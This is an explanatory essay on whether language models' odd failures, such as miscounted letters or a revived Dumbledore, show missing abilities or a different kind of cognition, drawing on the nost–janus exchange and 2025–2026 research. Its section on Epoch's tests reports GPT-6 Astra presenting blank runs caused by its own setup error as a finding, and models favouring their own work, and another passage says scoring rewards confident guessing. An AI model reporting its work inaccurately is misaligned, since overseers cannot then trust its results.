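# Do the odd failures of language models show that something is missing, or a different way of thinking?

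## What counts as an odd failure, and how does a model produce text?

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them, and the strongest models write working software and prove theorems. They also make mistakes that people of similar ability hardly ever make. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a short word, or write a story in which a dead character is alive again a page later. Researchers disagree about what such mistakes show. Some think the model lacks a component that real competence needs. Others think the model is capable but makes odd mistakes because it is organised, trained or situated differently from a person.

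An early example comes from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) quotes parts of a long text by the model. The text starts by copying the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film almost word for word, and it stays accurate until it reaches the plot. In its version of the plot, a fan dreams that the late headmaster, Albus Dumbledore, is alive and in critical condition at the Ministry of Magic, and Harry and his friends set out to rescue him. Later, "Lucius disarms Dumbledore, and an enraged Bellatrix kills him." Harry then wakes to find Dumbledore in the hospital wing with his friends and the rest of the school. At the very end, the text switches without a break from plot summary to film review: "I liked this movie as it is full of action and adventure."

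Each piece of this is a fair imitation of its genre, but nost thinks nobody would write the whole, even as satire or experimental fiction, because it is inconsistent about who is alive. To find this sample, nost had to search through plenty of unobjectionable output, so it shows that GPT-3 could fail this way but not how often it did.

### From probabilities to text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens match words fairly closely, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. The model receives each token as a single unit, not as a row of letters, which matters when a question concerns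 spelling.

A language model generates text in a loop. The model takes in the text so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's illustration, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling. If it draws "all", it adds that to the end of the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which now gives 0.77 to "the" and 0.17 to "your". The loop runs until the software draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a set length.

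Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model therefore conditions on its own earlier output as well as on what the user wrote. The basic loop keeps no separate record of the plot. If Bellatrix has killed Dumbledore in the story, that can affect the next token only because the words describing it are in the text and the model's computation uses them.

The context window is the stretch of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, perhaps three or four pages. Current models can draw on tens or hundreds of thousands of words, and some on more.

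Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they stand. At any other temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (The slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture give an equivalent formula, which divides the model's raw scores by T before turning them into probabilities.)

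In an invented example, the text so far reads "Harry woke in the hospital wing and saw", Dumbledore died a page earlier, and there are only three possible continuations, each one token long. The model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.80, "Hagrid" 0.15 and "Dumbledore" 0.05. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the software squares the three probabilities to get 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025, then divides each by their sum, 0.665. At temperature 2 the power is one half, so it takes square roots instead.

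| Next token | Model's own probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 80% | 96.2% | 59.4% |
| Hagrid | 15% | 3.4% | 25.7% |
| Dumbledore | 5% | 0.4% | 14.9% |

The model picks "Dumbledore", the dead character, once in 20 draws at temperature 1, about once in 270 at temperature 0.5, and about once in seven at temperature 2. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the candidates. If the model had ranked "Dumbledore" first, a lower temperature would have made the error more frequent, and a temperature near zero would have made it practically certain.

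Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, note that sharply peaked probabilities lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. In their example of incoherent text, produced by the small open model Mistral-7B at temperature 3, the text starts with a professor speaking a foreign dialect into her phone and drifts within two sentences to half-planets and the hour in Moscow. Developers therefore often remove unlikely tokens before the model's next token is drawn. One common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total.

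OpenAI used this method for its published GPT-3 samples, with a temperature of 1 and a share of 85%. In the invented example, that rule would remove "Dumbledore", since "Ron" and "Hagrid" cover 95%. nost does not give the settings behind the Harry Potter text. If they were the same, the method excluded the least likely tokens at every step, so the revival must have come from tokens to which the model gave a reasonably high probability.

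### Base models, assistants and reasoning models

The original GPT-3, released in 2020, was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text. A base model can answer questions because answers often follow questions in its training data. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". "Charles" is a likely next token, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is even more likely.

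Training rewards a base model for predicting text accurately, even when the text is wrong. Thousands of people wrote the training text, some of them knowing much less than others, and a good prediction of an ignorant writer includes that writer's mistakes. nost argues that much of a base model's task is to work out which abilities it should not display at a given point. If so, people who simply prompt a base model can vastly underestimate its abilities, and a wrong answer may be a good prediction of what a bad student would write.

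Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. In instruction tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model continues its training on a collection of questions and commands, each with an appropriate response. Developers then usually train it on people's preferences, so that responses human raters liked become more probable. A system prompt, which is text the user normally does not see, comes before the user's words and sets the assistant's role and tone. The training and the system prompt change the probabilities but not the loop that produces the text.

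A reasoning model is trained further, typically by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out its working before it answers. The working consists of ordinary tokens, which the loop produces one at a time and adds to the text, so the probabilities for the answer depend on all of the working, including any intermediate results and corrections. This lets the model calculate in steps and correct mistakes before it answers, which it can't do if the first token of its reply must be the answer.

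These differences limit what we can conclude from one failure. The Dumbledore sample is evidence about how a base model from 2020 continued a text. We would learn more if an assistant or a reasoning model lost track of which characters had died despite clear instructions to keep the plot consistent.

### Five ways to fail half a test

Suppose someone gets half the questions on a maths test wrong. nost lists five ways in which that could happen, and the list is a good basis for saying what makes a failure odd:

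- The test-taker knows the techniques for half the questions and has no idea about the others.
- The test-taker can do every question but gets tired or distracted as the test goes on.
- The test-taker can do every question but fails on half of them at random, in a way that nobody can predict or explain.
- The test-taker can do every question but is sensitive to wording, and so fails at "solve for X" where "find X" would have gone well.
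- The test-taker ignores the purpose of the test and plays the part of a student of some unspecified skill. After one stray mistake, staying in character means making the same mistake everywhere.

A teacher who sees a mark of 50% on a mathematics test thinks of the human causes, which are gaps in knowledge and tiredness. The teacher can then infer something about which mathematics the pupil has learned or how long the pupil can concentrate. According to nost, language models have random lapses, react to wording and play characters all the time. If a model gets 50% for one of those reasons, we can infer very little from the mark about what the model can or cannot do.

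An odd failure is a mistake that a person with the same apparent ability would almost never make. "Apparent ability" means the ability an observer would expect from the rest of the performance, so a wrong sum is odd in the middle of a sound proof but not from a six-year-old. Because the comparison is with people, the definition describes how a failure looks and leaves its cause open.

nost's claim about the three non-human ways rests on experience more than measurement. The blogger had read tens of thousands of samples, many of them from a Tumblr bot that had written over 80,000 posts, and called the conclusion a subjective sense. The essay is an unfinished draft, and by the time it appeared nost no longer endorsed all of it. The point about playing a character also applies most directly to base models, since an assistant's training pushes it towards one fairly steady character who is trying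 to be right.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) draw a similar contrast in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They observe that human errors come at the edges of what a person knows. These errors cluster, so one calculus mistake makes another likely, and people tend to admit ignorance when they make them. Model errors, they write, come at seemingly random times and with full confidence, and a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The cabbage comparison is rhetorical, not a measured result. They also warn against calling too many failures odd, since small changes of wording can drastically shift people's survey answers too. Sensitivity to wording is odd only when the change would not trouble a person, such as replacing "solve for" with "find".

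Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) define the idea formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the error. They call a minimal set of questions a keystone if nobody with any of the usual human misunderstandings could answer all of them correctly. A system has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the whole keystone correctly but still has the concept wrong. In their opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that did not rhyme, and then recognised the mistake.

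The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as evidence of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. For yes-or-no classification, the reported failure rate is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means pure guessing, so roughly 27% of the answers were wrong. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the group, did better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying, about the same at producing examples and worse at editing.

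Not all of these errors are odd in the sense used here. The test relies on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but many people can recite the rules of the Shakespearean sonnet and still write bad pentameter. The rhyming error is a stronger case of an odd failure, because few people who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme and hear that a verse fails to rhyme would offer that verse as an example.

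### Ignorance, invention and oddity

When a model fails because its training data didn't cover a technique or ended before some event, the cause is ordinary ignorance, like that of a person who skipped the lesson or missed the news.

Invented facts are harder to classify. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). Their explanation is mostly statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not learned. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Later training does not stop this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing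 for "I don't know", so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance, which is also why students bluff in exams.

So a plausible invented fact is usually not an odd failure, however much trouble it causes. The three different dates are also less odd than they may seem if each attempt began a new conversation. A person would at least repeat the first guess, but the model would have had no earlier guess in its context window to repeat.

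The same researchers also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and some answers from Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were as high as 6 and 7. This fully counts as an odd failure, because the question itself contains everything needed to answer it and any literate adult can do so.

People commonly use *hallucination* for both cases, which hides the difference between them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses the word for any fluent output that is false, unsupported or unfaithful to its context, which would include the resurrected Dumbledore. The study tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions, in a setting that gave the models only names to go on, and found hallucination rates between 2.50% and 37.23%. Such figures show that models still commonly invent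 things, but they don't measure how often odd failures occur.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to the lack of a pattern to learn, as with birthdays. Other errors arise because the model has the wrong form to capture the pattern, as when a straight line has to divide the points inside a circle from those outside. Counting letters follows an exact rule, so the lack of a pattern cannot explain the miscount.

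## What do the two readings claim, and how have their forecasts fared?

The miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" fit either of the two explanations researchers give for odd failures. The missing-structure reading is that the model lacks a component or algorithm, and the different-cognition reading is that the model is capable but differs from a person in ways that cause the failures. Both readings appear in a 2021 discussion in which nost's essay drew a long reply from janus, another blogger with a lot of hands-on experience of GPT-3. They agreed about most of what they had seen but interpreted it differently.

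### The 2021 exchange

By 2021 nost had stopped thinking of models as knowing facts or having skills. A model would get a fact right, then wrong, then right again. nost saw these as stretches of success and failure at imitating thousands of kinds of people, "the products of barely-coupled subsystems", rather than signs of a stable store of skills. If that is correct, the question "Does GPT-3 know this?" often has no single answer, because different prompts may use different parts of the network, only some of which have the fact.

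janus liked the phrase and supplied some evidence for it. The task was to sort a list of five integers. GPT-3 sorted 28% of lists correctly when the prompt described the task in plain English, and 50% when the prompt included ten solved examples. When the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python and had no examples at all, the figure was 76%. (Putting five different numbers in random order succeeds once in 120 tries, so even 28% is far from guessing.) The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. The ability must already have been in the network, and the form of the question decided how much of it came out.

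janus took this to mean that GPT-3 had learned the deep pattern but often failed to reach it. janus also thought people underrate language models because the models learn in roughly the opposite order from children. Children learn fundamentals first, such as object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, and learn style years later. Language models can write like a famous author before they can keep track of the objects in a room. Someone who sees a model at that stage finds polished writing without sense, and may conclude that the model will never get beyond it. janus thought that models were approaching the same deep patterns from another direction, and pointed out that GPT-3 no longer struggled much with object permanence, which a GPT-2 user might have thought a permanent weakness.

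nost answered with a different account of the sorting result, which the blogger called hand-wavy. Early in training, the network learns regularities such as syntax. These let it store text in a very compressed form, and much of the later training goes into storing more of it. Given a prompt, the network in effect averages over a huge number of stored texts that resemble the prompt in one way or another, so that superficial features cancel out and deeper ones add up. Compression of this kind does not need understanding. Someone who cannot follow a treatise on algebraic geometry can still shrink the file with a zip program.

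On this account, GPT-3 sorts a list by averaging traces of many programming tutorials, each showing a short list before and after sorting, and contains no sorting algorithm. The average usually puts a short list of small numbers in order. nost also proposed that an ability that comes and goes with the context comes from memorised material, while one that holds almost everywhere, as English syntax does, is real abstraction.

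Janus's three percentages fit both accounts. The accounts differ over lists unlike those in tutorials, such as very long lists or lists of unusual items, where an average of remembered examples should fail but an algorithm should still work. Neither blogger reported testing such lists. A later commenter in the thread raised the central question of how far compressed memorisation can go towards general intelligence before it starts to fail.

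### The case that something is missing

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the best-known current argument from odd failures in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can fail at primary-school problems, or answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with an equivalent wording. Skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar tasks in people but often doesn't in models, an unevenness now called "jagged intelligence".

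Her main example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but a solver who subtracts the five gets 185. All the models they tested did substantially worse when such details were added. The study took place in 2025, so its results don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

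Mitchell traces the unevenness to the way models learn. People seek out information, intervene in the world, have bodies and care about what happens to them, whereas a language model learns by predicting text. She concludes that whatever internal models of the world these systems have "are not like ours". The missing-structure reading needs a stronger conclusion, because an internal model can differ from ours and still be adequate. Having a body would also not obviously help with the kiwi problem. Mitchell accepts part of the rival view. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and recommends that researchers study it with methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

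Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, goes further. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry over less of what they learn to new situations. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and it can alternate between the two for some time.

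Sutskever was not sure why this happens but suggested two possible causes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, may make it too narrowly focused. Or companies may choose training tasks that resemble the public tests, so that models do better on the tests than in ordinary work. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He and Patel agreed that a student who also did well, but after only 100 hours of practice, would probably have the better career.

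So far, this explanation rests on unusual training, and the different-cognition reading could accept all of it. Sutskever also claims that human learning depends on some principle that current methods lack. Evolution could explain why people learn to see and walk so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to easily explain why people also learn them quickly and robustly. He infers that people have a better general method of learning.

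One candidate for that method is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but a reasoning model trained in the simplest way gets one score at the end of a long attempt, and the training applies that score to every step. However, Sutskever said that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, so the lack of one is not the fundamental gap. He declined to share his opinion about what the gap is, because companies no longer discuss all their ideas freely. Outsiders therefore have an argument that something is missing but no description of it to test. He also acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than people think.

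### The case for a different kind of mind

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, starts from similar facts. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that AI is "grown more than designed", in that developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. He holds that such an intelligence is not directly comparable with ours. It may surpass people in enough ways to be very useful or very dangerous while remaining behind them in others. He adds that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, which would by itself make a system's abilities uneven.

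The essay is about safety, and Pachocki does not discuss miscounted letters or dead characters. But he gives a reason not to read human causes into a machine's failures. A process unlike human learning made the system, so we can't assume that it generalises as people do. He and Sutskever hardly differ on that point, though Sutskever calls the difference a deficiency. Pachocki says the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, which is a good reason to be cautious about calling the difference either a deficiency or another way of thinking.

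Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, take the idea of an alien mind more literally. They note that Pachocki uses the phrase mostly to describe where the intelligence came from and what it can do, whereas they ask whether a model uses distinctions for which people have no concept. They define xeno-representations as distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to concepts of their own.

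Pierucci and colleagues imagine a model with an internal feature that responds to an insincere promise, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, a legal exception that changes how a rule reads, and a step near the end of a program that changes its output. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly covers these cases, but the model's distinction might be more exact than any phrase we have.

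Their mathematical argument is that if a network had infinitely many internal states, some ways of dividing those states into two groups would have no description. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so all descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every division of an infinite set. A real network has a finite number of states, N, which can be divided in 2^N ways (about 10^90 for only 300 states), so most descriptions would be far too long to use.

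This proves less than it may seem to, because nearly all of those divisions are arbitrary and no network would ever use them, as Pierucci and colleagues point out. Experiments would have to settle whether X has any members, and they propose some but don't report a discovery. Researchers would need to find an internal structure that recurs reliably, changes the model's behaviour when they alter it, and resists any stable human label. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that nobody has found one because interpretability researchers mostly look for things they can already name, such as refusal or sentiment.

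If xeno-representations exist, a failure that looks senseless to people could follow a rule they have no word for. Unlike a random slip, it would then recur under the same internal conditions. Nobody has yet traced a particular odd failure to a xeno-representation.

### How a capable system can fail

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) offer a more useful defence of the different-cognition reading in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They rely on the distinction between competence and performance. Competence is a system's computational capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely its behaviour meets that standard in a given test. The two can differ, as when a student does well in an exam by cheating, or does badly because of panic despite knowing the material.

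Psychologists studying people try not to read too much into either a success or a failure. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models usually question a model's successes but take its failures at face value. They describe three kinds of factors that can make a competent model fail.

Task demands are the skills a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested in two ways whether models were sensitive to grammar. In one test, they showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better sentence. In the other, they checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, so a model can apparently be sensitive to grammar and still be poor at answering questions about it.

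A dispute over analogies shows how hard these cases can be. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to?" (The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places on.) Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet, and the models did worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, and that models count badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

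**Limits on computation.** A model that must answer immediately can do only as much computing as one pass through its network allows. Theoretical work shows that this is too little for many problems that need a series of steps. Letting the model write out its working lifts the limit, because every extra token brings another pass. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can also repeat its internal computation without writing anything down. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more repetitions, with no change to the network, it favoured "glow sticks".

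A network can contain a good method and a bad one at the same time, and the bad one can interfere with the good one. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network formed a method that would work for any pair of numbers, but for a while it still did badly on new problems because answers it had memorised interfered. Its results improved when further training removed the memorised answers.

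This last finding weakens the sign that nost proposed. An unreliable ability may come from memorised text alone, as nost thought, but it may also come from a real algorithm that competes with memorised text, and the two look the same from outside. The experiment used a tiny network with a single task, though, so it shows that such interference can happen but not that it explains the failures of large models.

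Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike ours cannot be real competence. A general algorithm for addition counts as competence even if it is very different from the one taught in schools, but a table of memorised sums does not, because it fails on any sum not in the table.

With enough ingenuity, anyone could use this defence to blame any failure on an interfering factor, and then no failure would ever count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf try to prevent this by requiring that the cause of the failure lie outside the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. The rule is sensible but hard to apply without looking inside the network, which they recommend doing. It also leaves the alphabet dispute unsettled, since someone could reasonably say that keeping track of positions is part of solving that kind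 of analogy. They claim only that a failure is evidence of incompetence and a success is evidence of competence, and that later findings can overturn either conclusion.

### Two senses of "missing"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "missing" in two senses. The trained network may lack an algorithm, as nost supposed in the case of sorting. Or the system that runs the network may lack a part, such as space to write out its working, a store of notes or a calculator. The second sense also covers nost's suggestion that good reasoning needs a critic to reject drafts that a generator produces.

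If the network lacks an algorithm, developers must train it further or train a different network, whereas if the system lacks a part, they can add it and leave the network as it is. Sutskever's complaint is about the training method, but the flaw he describes would result in missing algorithms, because a network that learns poorly will fail to acquire algorithms that a person would pick up.

Letter counting shows why the distinction between the network and the whole system matters. A model with a Python interpreter can write a short program that counts the Ds in any word. The whole system then has everything it needs to count letters, even though the network on its own may still have no reliable way to do so.

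A constraint explanation blames a failure on the conditions a model works under. The basic test is to remove one suspected constraint and ask the same trained network the same questions again. If the failure goes away, the network had what it needed and the constraint was to blame. If the failure remains, the network may lack the algorithm, or another constraint may still be in force, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

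The change must also not supply the ability being tested. Giving a model more room to work through a problem meets this condition, but giving it a Python interpreter for a counting task does not, because the interpreter can already count. Janus's sorting experiment meets the condition because only the form of the prompt changed. Failures fell from 72% of lists to 24%, so the form of the question accounts for about two thirds of the failures under the plain English prompt and leaves the other third unexplained.

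### Did abstract reasoning amount to little?

nost's essay is unusual in this debate because it made forecasts that people can check. It predicted that larger models would have a great effect on the world and yet be "banal". They would automate routine work with language, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. It would become easier to get text from them that sounded like abstract reasoning, they would remain weak at such reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it.

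That forecast was wrong. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The first was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that any two corners of a flat-sided shape in many dimensions are connected by a fairly short path along its edges. The number of edges in the path was supposed to grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The AI disproved the conjecture, and the proof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The second solution is a method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear limits. The number of arithmetic steps the method takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have.

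There have been other such successes. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of math problems that go up to research level, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning.

The proofs also weaken the case for compressed memorisation. Nobody had written a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so no model could have recalled one. A model might still have recombined techniques from proofs in its training text, but mathematicians do that too, and few people would call it a failure to reason.

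The proofs can't settle whether nost was right about GPT-3. The forecast was about larger versions of the same kind of model, built with more data and computing power, and nost doubted that a network with a fixed number of layers could do much searching or recursion. Developers have since added training in written reasoning, and Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", a term for networks that run some of their layers more than once. A defender of the missing-structure reading can therefore say that something was missing and that developers have supplied it. This defends the diagnosis of GPT-3, but it gives no reason to think that today's models lack the same thing. Here janus's side of the argument did better, because janus had expected people to overcome many of the weaknesses by filtering outputs, training models further and building them into larger systems.

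A proof is also a system's best output rather than a typical one, so it shows that the system can reach a result but not how many times it fails along the way.

### Are the remaining failures any more sensible?

nost's other forecast was about the failures themselves. Larger models would make fewer odd mistakes, but those that remained would be just as senseless. GPT-4 would kill and revive Dumbledore a little less often than GPT-3, and it would still do it.

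nost compared this to a Fourier series, which builds a shape by adding up smooth waves. Suppose the shape is a square wave, which jumps suddenly between two levels. With more waves, the sum gets closer to the right value at any fixed point away from the jump. Close to the jump it always overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Extra waves squeeze the overshoot into a narrower space without making it smaller. In the same way, a larger model would go on for longer without a mistake and then fall exactly as hard.

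The best recent evidence on this comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gave models tasks from its own work and graded them as it would its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

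An earlier round, described in Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, gives more detail on particular mistakes. One task was to make a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples supplied. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do.

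Most of these mistakes are not odd, because people, including well-educated ones, often make crowded charts, recycle ideas and are too fond of their own work. The blank answers are harder to classify. A beginner might well mistake a fault in the set-up for a discovery, but a researcher as capable as GPT-6 Astra otherwise appears to be would probably look at a few of the blank runs first, so this mistake is arguably odd. Even so, it is easy to see how it came about, unlike the mistake about Dumbledore in the hospital wing.

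This evidence suggests that the failures of leading models have become more sensible, contrary to what nost expected, but it is thin. Epoch's graders measured the quality of the work, not whether a person would have made the same mistakes. nost's forecast was also about rare failures, and a small set of work tasks could easily miss a collapse that happens once in several thousand outputs. The studies also don't measure how much rarer odd failures have become, since they did not test GPT-3 on the same tasks. The closest evidence of a trend is that Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

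The studies give firmer support to Mitchell's point about unevenness. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, yet Hong found GPT-6.2 Astra 17 percentage points behind on real work. Their predecessors also differed by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

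janus had expected the loosely connected abilities of GPT-3 to become more unified as models grew. The gap between the two models' index scores and their work suggests that this has not fully happened, although two human employees with the same exam results can also differ a good deal in how well they do the job.

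## Does the random choice of words cause the failures?

The simplest constraint explanation is that sampling causes the failures. A model can give most of its probability to a sensible continuation and still produce a foolish one, because the words are drawn at random. In the invented hospital-wing example, "Dumbledore" had a probability of 5%, so it would be drawn about once in 20 tries. A reader who saw only that draw might conclude that the model had lost track of who was dead.

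The longer a text is, the more likely random sampling is to put a serious error somewhere in it. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being a serious slip, and the slips were independent, a story of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one about 63% of the time. These slips would look odd, because a novelist who knows that a character is dead does not bring him back by chance.

If this explanation is right, the same prompt should fail on some runs and succeed on others. A better way of choosing tokens from the same probabilities should also remove many of the failures. Researchers have tested both predictions.

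### What a wrong answer can show

Gwern Branwen, a writer who tested GPT-3 at length in 2020, wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." If GPT-3 answers a hard question correctly, it probably has the knowledge. If it answers wrongly, the prompt may be poor or the random choice of words unlucky, and another attempt may succeed. Gwern compared this to an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose. Before deciding that language models could not do a task, Gwern would rule out four other causes: a short context window, a bad prompt, tokens that hide the spelling of words, and noisy sampling.

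A right answer shows knowledge only if guessing would rarely produce it, so the first half of the maxim needs that condition. If a model guesses ten times at a yes-or-no question, it will give the right answer at least once 99.9% of the time. The blog post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warns that casual users did something similar, retrying until they got a good reply and sharing only that one.

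A researcher can also read the model's probabilities directly, without sampling any words. Gwern did this with parity, the task of saying whether a row of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. GPT-3 gave the answers 0 and 1 almost exactly equal probability, no matter how many solved examples the prompt contained. Because nothing was sampled, bad luck can't explain that result, but a bad prompt still could.

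### Turning the randomness off

Removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, can make things worse, as Gwern pointed out in a comment under *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*. If the most likely token leads to a wrong answer, GPT-3 will return that answer every time. It might be right almost every time if the software instead drew several answers at temperature 1 and kept the one with the highest total probability. Gwern said that some of the GPT-3 failures in circulation were of this kind.

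For example, suppose a model is asked who killed Dumbledore and gives "Snape did" a probability of 0.40, "It was Draco" 0.30 and "It was Voldemort" 0.30. "Snape did" is correct and is the most likely answer, but both wrong answers start with "It", so "It" has a probability of 0.60 as the first word. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely next word, so it starts with "It" and names the wrong killer on every run. If it instead draws 20 answers at temperature 1 and keeps the one with the highest probability, it will almost certainly give the right answer.

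A careful test therefore uses more than one setting. In August 2020 Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, reported 157 tests, 148 of them run at both temperature zero and temperature 0.7. They had earlier looked for failures through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used a modified GPT-3. According to Gwern, GPT-3 itself solved half of the questions that the game had failed. The game changed the prompt and the model as well as the sampling, so sampling alone can't explain those failures.

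### When the selection software breaks

In August and September 2025, faulty software made Claude produce text much stranger than an unlucky draw would. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent requests to the wrong servers and did not affect how tokens were chosen. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as the Thai word for "hello" in an English answer.

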